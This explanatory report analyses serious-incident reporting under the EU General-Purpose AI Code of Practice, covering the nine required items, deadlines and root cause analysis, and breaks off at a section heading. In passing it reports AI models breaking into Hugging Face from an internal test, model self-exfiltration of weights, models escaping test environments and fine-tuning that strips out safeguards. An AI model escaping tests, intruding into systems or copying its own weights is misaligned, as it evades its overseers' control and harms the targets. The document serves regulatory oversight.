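# Causal analysis in serious incident reports under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

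## The reporting duty and the nine items a report must contain

Under EU AI law, a serious incident report is a document that the provider of a highly capable AI model sends to the European AI Office after its model has played a part in grave harm. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires these reports but barely specifies what they must contain. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides the detail. A provider that signs the chapter, a "Signatory", commits to reporting nine items of information about each serious incident.

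Seven of the nine items concern causes in a broad sense, including how the incident unfolded, what part the model had in it, why the model behaved as it did, and what the provider has done in response. The AI Office keeps the reports confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which protects business secrets and other sensitive information. A company's public post about an incident is therefore separate from its report to the AI Office and may not reflect the report's contents.

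### Which models and which incidents

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and run inside many kinds of product, including AI agents. The reporting duty applies only to the few such models that pose "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reproduces the Act's definition of that term as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents among its examples.

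In practice, the first test for systemic risk is the amount of computation used to train the model. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. For the models that typically underlie AI agents, autonomy and tool use can determine the classification, according to preliminary Commission guidance.

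Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

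That list does not include cyberattacks as such. The Code sets a reporting deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", but where the Code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. So it is not obvious that every break-in by an AI agent is reportable. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on one such event, the "RubyGems" incident. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the best-known intrusion of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

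The Hugging Face intrusion began inside an internal test, which also raises the question of whether the reporting duty covers incidents during testing. Recital 115 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*) refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the Code extends reporting to the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. Both suggest that incidents in testing are covered. However, a recital only guides the reading of a law's articles, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the rules cover models that escape a test environment.

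### A binding duty and a voluntary Code

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The law firm act legal quotes the full provision, a single sentence, in its note *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provision does not mention a chain of events or a root cause, and every specific requirement to explain causes comes from the Code.

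The Code is best read as one recognised way to comply with the Act, which binds everyone. The law firm Paul Weiss says that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and is a guide to duties the Act already imposes. A note by act legal calls the reporting commitments "a set of binding obligations", which is hard to reconcile with its description of the Code as voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code an adequate tool for showing compliance, and promises Signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the first of the Code's objectives states that adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance.

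The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter matters only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the Code as of late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

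A company that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c). *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that it may show compliance by other appropriate means, but it has no agreed list of what a report must contain. If a Signatory files a final report without a root cause analysis, the AI Office can point to the item that the Signatory promised to include. With a non-signatory, the argument would be about whether "relevant information" includes a root cause analysis. Signing also affects enforcement. When the European Commission (2025) invited providers to sign, it announced that it would focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

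These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require risk mitigation, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues with providers remain the first choice, and the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also limit enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

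### The nine items

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists the nine items. The table gives them in their original order, with each item's causal group and the report in which it is first due.

| Item | What the Signatory reports | Causal group | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation | None | Initial report |
| 2 | The resulting harm, and the victim or affected group | None | Initial report |
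| 3 | The chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident | Chain of events | Initial report |
| 4 | The model involved | Model involvement | Initial report |
| 5 | A description of the available material that sets out the model's involvement | Model involvement | Initial report |
| 6 | What, if anything, the Signatory has done or intends to do in response | Remedial measures | Initial report |
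| 7 | What, if anything, the Signatory recommends that the authorities do | Remedial measures | Initial report |
| 8 | A root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them | Root cause and related patterns | Final report |
| 9 | Patterns from monitoring the model on the market that may connect to the incident, such as data on near misses | Root cause and related patterns | Final report |

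In item 9, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code contains no general duty to report near misses individually, so they appear in a serious incident report only under item 9, and only if the Signatory can reasonably connect them to an incident that did happen.

The nine items are a minimum, since Signatories promise to include "at least" these. Signatories provide the information to the best of their knowledge and redact anything that other EU law requires them to withhold. If a Signatory does not yet have some of the information, it must say so in the report, so that readers know the item was not overlooked. The level of detail should suit the severity of the incident.

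That last condition gives Signatories considerable discretion. The Code has no severity scale or model answer, and prescribes no method for any of the causal items. Two Signatories could describe similar intrusions, one in a paragraph and the other in forty pages, and both could argue that they had complied. The AI Office could press the first for more, but it would be arguing about what is "appropriate", a word that the Code's glossary ties to the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

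Signatories also promise to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents to improve their own assessment of systemic risk. The investigation covers the nine items required in a report but is not limited to them. The company whose model was involved conducts the investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists this among the weaknesses of the European arrangement, which does not require an independent external investigation.

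A Signatory must first learn that an incident has occurred. Harm from a model may occur inside another company's product or in a conversation that none of the provider's employees read. Under Measure 9.1, Signatories therefore review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also make reporting easier for users and for companies that build on the model by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

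### Initial, intermediate and final reports

The deadline for the initial report, which covers items 1 to 7, depends on the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
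| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Model weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The reporting deadlines probably reflect urgency, since an attack or an outage may still be spreading when the report arrives, and authorities can do something about it. They don't follow a simple ranking of gravity, because providers have five times as long to report a death as a disrupted power grid.

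The reporting deadlines run from when the Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be weeks after the event. They also apply where the Signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Signatory therefore has to form a provisional view on causation long before its root cause analysis is due, to know whether it must report and by when. The Code allows late reports only "in exceptional circumstances", and gives no examples.

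While an incident remains unresolved, the Signatory updates its initial report at least every four weeks. These intermediate reports correct earlier reports and add information from the list as it becomes available, so the AI Office may receive parts of items 8 and 9 before the final report. The final report covers all nine items and is due no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures.

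Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its model carried out a serious cyberattack. The initial report is due by 6 March. If the company files it that day, the first update is due by 3 April, with further updates at least every four weeks. If the company adopts its corrective measures on 20 May, the final report, with the complete root cause analysis, is due by 19 July, about twenty weeks after the discovery.

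If the company had taken until November to adopt those measures, the final deadline would have moved to the new year. The Code sets no date by which an incident must be resolved. The four-weekly updates are the main check on delay, and they need to include new information only "as available". A company may also cover several similar incidents in its reports on the first one, if it meets the first one's deadlines. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could make it harder to see whether the later incidents had the same causes, unless the company carefully separates the incidents.

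### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template, in PDF and Word, for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) gives its stated aim as consistent and transparent reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes its fields as in line with the information under Commitment 9, the part of the Code that contains the nine items. The template therefore largely repeats the Code in form layout. Because it is meant to help demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c) itself, a company that has not signed the Code could presumably use it too.

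The law firm act legal remarked that, with reporting in stages, one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the form has none. This matters for causal analysis because a blank under "root cause" is normal in an initial report but a failing in a final one.

Neither Digital Policy Alert nor act legal mentions codes or a fixed menu of answers for the causal fields, and the Code's text calls for description throughout. Both summaries are short and may have left out such details, so anyone preparing a report should check the template itself. The Code supplies no standard set of terms for causes that such a menu could use. If reports come in as free text, the AI Office will have to sort the causes itself before it can compare them across companies.

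The Commission has drafted another incident form that is easy to confuse with this one. It is for reports under Article 73 of the Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission released the draft for consultation in September 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents*, 2025). On the draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (European Commission, 2025), the reporter chooses the type of report from set answers that include "initial", "follow up" and "final". The accompanying draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) expressly leaves aside the Article 55(1)(c) duty, so its explanations do not automatically apply to general-purpose models.

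### Keeping records before an incident

In recital (j) of the safety chapter, Signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Such a clause is meant to encourage candour, because a company that expects its causal analysis to be treated as a confession has a strong reason to keep it thin. In November 2025, before the Commission could fine anyone, act legal compared the approach to data-breach notification under the EU's data protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to a sanction, but doubted whether the principle would hold in practice. Nothing in the recital prevents the AI Office from using the contents of a report in a later enforcement case.

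The second statement is that information about what led to an incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the Signatory hears of the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they have to start keeping track before any harm occurs. One of the nine items, the root cause analysis, has to describe the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, which a company cannot do if it deleted the relevant logs a month earlier. The company could still comply with the letter of Measure 9.2 by recording that the information is missing, but its report would contain almost no causal analysis.

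Measure 9.4 requires a Signatory to keep the documentation it gathers under the reporting commitment for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. If a log from January 2026 turns out to explain an incident in 2028, the Signatory must keep the log until at least 2033. The Code does not specify which logs to keep before an incident, or for how long.

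## The chain of events and the model's involvement

Items 3, 4 and 5 of Measure 9.2 cover the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. Any later explanation of an incident depends on these facts. All three items are due in the initial report, when the Signatory knows least, so it corrects them in later reports.

### Where the chain starts and stops

The chapter that Samwald and colleagues drafted does not specify where the chain of events starts, what counts as an event or what format to use, so a Signatory could submit a timeline, a diagram or two paragraphs of prose. The only rule on detail is the general one that it should suit the severity of the incident.

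Severity is an imperfect guide to how much detail this item needs, because an incident can do fairly limited harm and still reveal a dangerous weakness. Recital (c) of the chapter instead ties the level of detail in reporting to systemic risk, and under recital (i) Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating that risk. On that reading, an incident with modest harm but a worrying cause deserves a long account. A Signatory could still cite the wording of Measure 9.2 to justify a short one.

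Where a report starts the chain of events can change what it implies about responsibility. Suppose a model writes working attack code for a user, who then uses it to wipe a company's records. The chain could begin with the user's request. It could also begin two weeks earlier, when an engineer switched off a filter that would have blocked the request, or months earlier, when managers decided to release the model with that filter as its main protection. All three accounts would be accurate, but a reader of the first would probably blame only the user.

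The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose. The same method can be used to decide how far back the chain of events in item 3 should go. The ordinary meaning of "led to" sets no limit. The surrounding text favours a long chain, since Commitment 9 covers relevant information about serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. The purpose is to reduce systemic risk, and a chain that begins with the user's request is of little use for that if the provider's own decisions come earlier. The most defensible chain therefore goes back far enough to include the decisions and safeguards that the provider would have to change to prevent a repeat.

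Two other parts of the Code can help a Signatory decide what belongs in the chain, although neither is written for incident reports. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk, including access to tools, the level of human oversight, the release strategy and weak infrastructure security. A Signatory could check whether each source on the list played a part in the incident. Signatories must also develop "systemic risk scenarios" in advance, describing how a risk from the model might materialise. Comparing the real chain with those scenarios would show whether the Signatory had foreseen how the harm came about. The Code does not require this comparison in an incident report, but the AI Office could make part of it itself, because the Model Report contains the results of the Signatory's risk modelling.

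The end of the chain is also uncertain. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a "serious incident" is strictly the incident or malfunction that leads to the harm, not the harm itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which concerns high-risk AI systems, gives examples that fit this reading, such as misclassifications and unexpected system behaviour. Taken literally, item 3 covers only what led up to the model's failure, and item 2 covers the resulting harm and the victim, so neither item would cover the steps between the failure and the harm.

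In the example of the wiped records, a report that follows the literal reading could leave out how the attacker got into the company's network and why its backups failed. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this. A Signatory also needs those steps to decide whether its model's involvement "led to" a reportable harm at all. It therefore makes sense to trace the chain of events all the way to the harm.

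The nine items omit the date on which the Signatory became aware of its model's involvement, since item 1 covers only the start and end of the incident. The AI Office will need this date because the reporting deadline runs from it. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has separate fields for the date and time of detection and for the date the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable. A Signatory can add both dates to its chain of events, and without them an outsider could not tell from the nine items whether the report was on time.

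### What "directly or indirectly" adds

Recital 115 of the Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, covers cases in which the development or use of a model "causes" a serious incident. The words "directly or indirectly" in item 3 make it difficult to argue that an independent human decision between the model's output and the harm breaks the causal link, though "causes" might suggest this if read alone. The person who runs the attack code, the doctor who relies on a wrong answer and the company that connects a model to its payment system can all be part of the chain of events.

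The Code does not explain how strong an indirect link has to be. The nearest official explanation is the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which uses a "but for" test. Under this test, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm, in the form it took, would not have occurred without it. The draft also accepts a weaker version, in which the harm would probably not have occurred without it. One of its examples of indirect causation is an AI system that analyses a medical image incorrectly, leading a physician who relies on the analysis to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.

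This guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, so it does not govern reports under the Code. The European Commission's *AI Act: Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* (2025) invited comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. A Signatory can use the test to guide its analysis but cannot cite it as the standard for item 3.

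The test should be borrowed with care. It works well when one failure clearly made the difference, but badly when an attacker obtains the same working code from two companies' models, because the attack would have gone ahead with only one of them. Each company could then deny that its model was a cause. The Code's wording avoids this, since the root cause analysis in item 8 covers factors that "contributed" to the model's outputs, and a factor can contribute without being necessary.

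The draft guidance also limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. It excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors. That limit suits a product with a defined purpose, such as a tool for sorting job applications. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the Code's glossary defines the "use" of a model as use by the Signatory or other actors, without mentioning an intended purpose. A Signatory that left an unexpected misuse out of its report by analogy with the draft guidance would be relying on an exception that the Code does not contain.

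### Which model, and which version

Item 4 of the nine only requires the Signatory to name the model, but this is less simple than it looks because the glossary defines "model" unusually broadly. The term means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the same model may exist in many versions. The glossary's examples are versions fine-tuned (further trained) for different purposes, versions with access to different tools, and versions with different safety or security mitigations. The dispute over the Hugging Face intrusion is partly about whether the definition covers an internal research model.

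Each reference to "model" means the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". In an incident report, the relevant version is presumably the one that was running when the event occurred. A product name alone will rarely identify it, because a company may offer one model as a chat assistant with no tools, as a coding agent that can run commands, and as a less restricted version for vetted security researchers. The glossary uses tools and safeguards to distinguish versions, so a full answer to item 4 also names the tools and safeguards.

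Any later causal claim depends on knowing which version of the model was running and which safeguards and tools it had. A safeguard can have failed only if it was active in that version. If it was absent, the cause lies in the decision to run the model without it. If a report attributes an intrusion to a model's hacking ability, a reader needs to know whether the model had internet access, because without it the same model could have described the attack but not carried it out. An engineer who wants to reproduce the behaviour also needs the exact version, since one released a week later may give a different result.

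The provider should already have much of this information. Its Model Report has to describe the versions on the market or in use, how their risks and mitigations differ, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message). The entry under item 4 could refer to that description and add whatever was different at the time of the incident, such as a customer's replacement system prompt, which the Model Report would not show.

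For systemic risk assessment, "model" in the glossary generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A Signatory investigates incidents to inform that assessment, so it has to identify precisely which version was involved and then consider whether the others could behave the same way. Item 4 requires only the name of the model involved, so a report can be complete without mentioning the other versions.

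### Suspicion, evidence and explanation

A Signatory does not have to report an incident until it suspects a causal link. It must then describe its evidence in the first report and explain the cause by the final report. Each step has a different standard, and the table applies all three to the invented case of the wiped records.

| Task | Provision | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
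| Suspecting a causal link | Measure 9.3 | A "reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm | A journalist publishes part of the attack code, and it matches an output in the provider's logs |
| Describing the evidence | Measure 9.2, item 5 | A description of the available material on the model's involvement | Sixty logged requests from one account, the published code and an internal test that reproduced it |
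| Explaining the cause | Measure 9.2, item 8 | The outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them | An engineer had switched off a filter, and the model took the request for routine security work |

The Code does not quantify "reasonable likelihood". The term must mean something short of proof, since Measure 9.3 uses it alongside the stronger case in which a Signatory can "establish" the link.

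The wording of Measure 9.3 is also unclear about timing. The suspicion must concern a causal relationship, but the reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the model's "involvement". A provider might know on the first day that a victim had used its model, but find a reason to suspect a causal link only three weeks later. If use alone counts as involvement, the report would be overdue before the provider had a duty to file it. It makes more sense to treat involvement as a part in bringing about the harm, so that the deadline runs from the first reasonable suspicion. A careful Signatory would record both the date it learned of the use and the date it first had reason to suspect a causal link.

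Strong evidence that a model was involved in an incident may reveal very little about the cause. A complete transcript can prove that a model wrote the attack code without showing why its training to refuse such requests failed. A provider may also know of a flaw that would fully explain an incident but have no record that its model was involved.

Item 5 requires "a description of material available", so a Signatory can comply without handing over any logs. Model Reports, by contrast, must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. The Code has no similar requirement for incidents, even though people have suffered harm in them. Privacy and police investigations may explain the difference, but the AI Office still first sees the evidence through the company's description.

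A good description can make up for some of this. An entry that gives the account, the dates, the number of requests, whether the outputs are complete and who holds the originals would allow the AI Office to request a particular file, while an entry that reads only "server logs" would give it almost no information. It is also unclear whether "available" means available to the Signatory or existing anywhere. Listing material that others hold, such as a customer's records or a seized laptop, is safer, as long as the report makes clear that the Signatory has not seen it.

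### What a provider can see

How much a Signatory can report under items 3 to 5 depends mostly on where its model ran. If a Signatory offers an AI system built on its own model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model as part of that system. For everything else, the measure lists examples of monitoring methods, which Measure 9.1 requires Signatories only to "consider" when tracking serious incidents.

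Some of these methods gather information from outside the provider's own servers. They include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Others rely on data that only the provider has, such as privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis, or monitoring a model's hidden chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. When an agent has caused damage, that text may be the only record of what it was trying to do, although it is not always reliable.

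The AI Office has encouraged this kind of monitoring. At a meeting with Signatories on 17 July 2026, it explained how analysing model use after deployment can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The account mentions no new duty to collect such data.

A Signatory knows least about the chain of events when another company has built a product on the model (a "downstream provider") or altered the model itself (a "downstream modifier"). The Code cannot oblige a company that has not signed it to use a Signatory's reporting channels. Recital (e) recognises that cooperation may involve information-sharing agreements, but leaves the parties to make them. Even the technical documentation a Signatory keeps for the AI Office describes how the model fits into other systems only "insofar as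 the Signatory is aware".

Measure 9.2 allows for these limits by asking Signatories to track, document and report information "to the best of their knowledge". In the same measure, Signatories promise to investigate the causes and effects of the incident, so the phrase excuses only what they could not have found out with a reasonable effort. Commitment 9 links the effort to the severity of the incident and to "the degree of involvement of their model", so a provider whose model played a central part should search harder.

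A Signatory must record which information it does "not yet" have. This wording fits a gap that may close, such as a log that a customer has promised to send, better than it fits information that no longer exists or never did. But the final report has to cover all nine items, so if the gap is permanent, the Signatory should say so and explain why. The Code does not prescribe wording for this. A useful entry would name the missing information, who may hold it, what the Signatory did to obtain it, and which statements in the chain of events depend on it.

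The next three cases, all invented, show how differently these rules work when the provider no longer controls the model, when it keeps no record of the model's use, and when it has the records but cannot tell how they are connected.

### An openly released model that someone else altered

A company publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A stranger fine-tunes a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and posts the altered version online. Someone else runs that version on private hardware and uses it to attack a clinic, which permanently loses its patient records.

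The company has no logs of the attack and no way to get them, but it knows how it trained the original model, which safeguards it included and how easily its own testers could remove them. If the altered copy is still online, the company can download it and compare the two versions. If the original can already produce the attack code when asked in a slightly different way, the stranger's changes played a smaller part in the attack than they appear to have.

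Under item 4, the company has to decide whether the altered copy is still its model. The glossary counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model and does not specify who did the fine-tuning. The Code also requires safety mitigations to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of systemic risk. The company was therefore supposed to assess, before release, the risk that someone would strip out the safeguards. It could still object that a stranger's product is not its own. The cautious course is to name the original, identify the altered copy as closely as possible, and leave the legal question open in the report.

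The qualifier "to the best of their knowledge" excuses the company from supplying the missing prompts and outputs, but not from examining a copy of the model that anyone can download. Under item 5, the company would list the public copy, its own tests and any material that the police have released. It would also record that the attacker's machine, if it survives, holds the only record of what the model produced. Until someone examines that machine, the report should label the middle of the chain of events as an inference.

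### A business customer whose conversations the provider does not store

A pharmacy chain runs an assistant for its customers on a provider's model. Under the contract, the provider deletes each conversation as soon as the model has replied. A patient follows the assistant's advice on combining two medicines and ends up in intensive care. The patient's family tells a newspaper, and the provider learns of the case from the article.

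Here the model ran on the provider's own servers, but the text of the conversation is no longer available. The provider may still have metadata, such as the customer's account, the model version used, the time and length of each request, and whether a safety filter intervened. With this metadata, the provider may be able to show that the pharmacy's assistant sent a request at the time in question, but not what the patient typed or what the model replied. The mistake might have come from the model, from an outdated list of medicines that the pharmacy gave it, or from the patient misreading a correct answer.

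The pharmacy may have kept its own copy of the conversation, so the provider's first step is to ask for it. While the provider waits, it can rely on the phrase about best knowledge for the conversation's content, but that phrase would be a poor excuse if the provider never asked. If the pharmacy sends only a summary, the report should attribute that part of the chain to the pharmacy, which has its own interest in how the events are described.

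It is harder to say whether the provider can use missing records as an excuse when its own contract is the reason they are missing. Many customers have sound reasons to want their conversations deleted, but Signatories have also agreed to start keeping track before any harm occurs. A provider could meet both needs by having the customer keep the records and agree to release them after a serious incident. Without such an agreement, it should expect the AI Office to ask why it had none.

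In the initial report, the provider might state under item 5 that it holds only metadata, that it asked the pharmacy on a given date for the conversation, and that it has had no reply. The provider should update that entry in the next report. If the pharmacy refuses or has deleted its copy too, the root cause analysis in the final report will include no model output and can offer only possible causes, ideally with some indication of which are more likely.

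### A harm assembled from many harmless sessions

Over two months, one person opens forty sessions under six accounts with the same provider. In one session, the person asks the model for a program that lists the devices on a network. In others, the model writes code that compresses files, encrypts a folder or runs a task at night. Each request looks like ordinary programming work. The person combines the pieces into a tool and uses it to destroy an engineering firm's designs.

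Even if the provider has stored all forty sessions, it has no reason to see an attack until someone connects them, and it can hardly report an involvement that it does not suspect. That changes when the police find the six account names on a laptop. The provider can then find most of the evidence in its own files, so "to the best of their knowledge" excuses very few omissions from its report.

Under the "but for" test, none of the forty outputs is a cause when considered alone. The attack would probably have gone ahead without any one session, because the person could have asked again or copied a few lines from a textbook. But together the outputs may have saved an unskilled attacker weeks of work, or made the attack possible. Item 8 refers to the model's "outputs" in the plural, and item 3 does not require each event in the chain to be harmful in itself. The Signatory should therefore treat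 the sessions as a group and describe their combined effect.

The Signatory still has to choose which sessions to include in the chain of events. An investigator who knows about the attack may mistake an unrelated request for preparation. Matching the code in the finished tool against the logged outputs is a more reliable way to choose sessions than looking for similar topics. The report should state which method the Signatory used, so that the AI Office can judge whether the chain is too long or too short.

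The search may still miss some of the person's activity. The person may have had a seventh account or built part of the tool with another company's model, whose logs the Signatory cannot see. Older sessions may have passed their deletion date. A report that lists forty sessions without mentioning these possibilities would look complete, and the AI Office would have no reason to ask the other company for its records.

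## The root cause analysis

Item 8 of Measure 9.2 requires a "root cause analysis" to explain why the chain of events happened. The Code does not define the term, and act legal's list of the information that providers must report repeats item 8 in the Code's own words without adding a definition.

Other fields have used root cause analysis for decades, and hospitals borrowed it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a range of approaches and tools for establishing how and why an incident occurred, to prevent a repeat. A Signatory that reports only that it "carried out a root cause analysis" therefore tells the AI Office almost nothing about what it did.

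### The wording of item 8

The analysis must describe the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs. These factors include the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations.

The relevant output is easy to identify when a chatbot gives one wrong answer, but harder when an agent issues thousands of commands and messages in a day. The Code does not define "output", but the chapter's glossary refers to "trajectories and other outputs", which suggests that the term covers the step-by-step record of an agent's work. Describing only the last, harmful command is therefore probably not enough if earlier steps led to it.

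A contributing factor can be anything that made the output more likely, such as the model's training, the tools it could use or a customer's standing instructions. The "inputs used" are one such factor. They include the user's question, the system prompt, any documents the software retrieved to help the model answer, and the results that other programs returned. For an agent that browses the web, the decisive input may be text on a third-party website.

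A mitigation fails when it does not work as intended, for example when a filter crashes or a model's training to refuse dangerous requests does not cover an unusual phrasing. It is circumvented when someone, or the model itself, finds a way around it. A mitigation that the provider never built can neither fail nor be circumvented, but its absence can still contribute to the output, so the Signatory should report it.

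### Changes since the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, had earlier versions of items 8 and 9. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Description of outputs and factors | Part of the analysis, "as far as possible" | Comes "with" the analysis, without that qualifier |
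| Safeguards | "Potential failures or circumventions of safeguards" | "Failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations" |
| Link between safeguards and outputs | Failures must have "contributed to producing these outputs" | Failures are among the factors that contributed to the outputs |
| Item 9 | Known near misses before the incident | Patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses |

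The drafters probably deleted "as far as possible" to tidy the text rather than to make the duty stricter. They also deleted "as far as it is reconstructable" from the item on the chain of events. The two phrases were largely redundant because both versions of the measure ask for information "to the best of their knowledge".

The change from "safeguards" to "systemic risk mitigations" matters more. In the third draft, the commitment on safety frameworks listed "systemic risk mitigation" and "governance risk mitigation" separately, and the glossary defined neither. The final glossary defines systemic risk mitigations as safety, security and governance mitigations together. The wording of item 8 therefore now covers a company's internal rules and responsibilities.

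Another edit supports the opposite reading. The third draft required an analysis "including" the description, and its glossary defined "including" as introducing a minimum, so the description was only part of a larger analysis. The final Code has "with" instead, which the glossary does not define, so a Signatory could argue that the analysis need only contain the description. The drafters' notes to the third draft explain the new deadlines and a longer retention period but not the wording of the root cause analysis requirement.

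### Explaining the output or explaining the organisation

How far back the analysis has to go remains open. On a narrow reading, it only has to explain why the model produced the output. In the invented case of the wiped records, a narrow analysis would report that the model misread the request and that the filter was switched off. A broad analysis would also explain why one engineer acting alone could switch off the filter and why nobody noticed for two weeks.

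Two glossary entries support the broad reading. "Including" introduces a minimum and is "indicative of further items of the set", so the list of factors extends beyond the inputs and the failed mitigations. The definition of systemic risk mitigations includes governance mitigations, which come from Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Commitment 8, for example, requires clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk, enough staff, money and computing power for the people who hold them, and a healthy risk culture. If a provider left its safety team too small to check changes to filters, and the model produced the attack code as a result, the understaffing is a failed governance mitigation under item 8.

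The purpose of the reports supports the same conclusion, because a missing approval rule will still matter for assessing systemic risk long after someone has switched the filter back on.

The main objection is that, although the word "including" expands item 8's list of factors, every factor must have contributed to generating an output. If the provider took nine days to close the attacker's account, the delay may have made the harm worse, but it did not help to generate the original code. A provider could add that the Code deals with organisational failings elsewhere. Under Measure 1.3, Signatories assess their own safety framework at least once a year after a model's release, and this assessment covers any failures to adhere to the framework and the reasons for them.

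This objection limits the broad reading but does not defeat it. The Framework assessment may come months after the incident and need not explain the particular output. If item 8 covered only technical causes, the reference to governance in the definition of systemic risk mitigations would have no effect in item 8. On the better reading, the analysis must cover organisational causes that helped produce the output, such as a hurried release or an unchecked change to a filter. Organisational failings that only worsened the harm afterwards belong in the chain of events and in the wider investigation of causes and effects that Measure 9.2 requires.

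That boundary is less clear with agents. An agent that breaks into a network may keep issuing commands for days. If the provider ignores an alert on the first day, that failure contributes to every command that follows. A slow response can therefore be a cause of later outputs even though it did not cause the first one.

### Three methods of analysis

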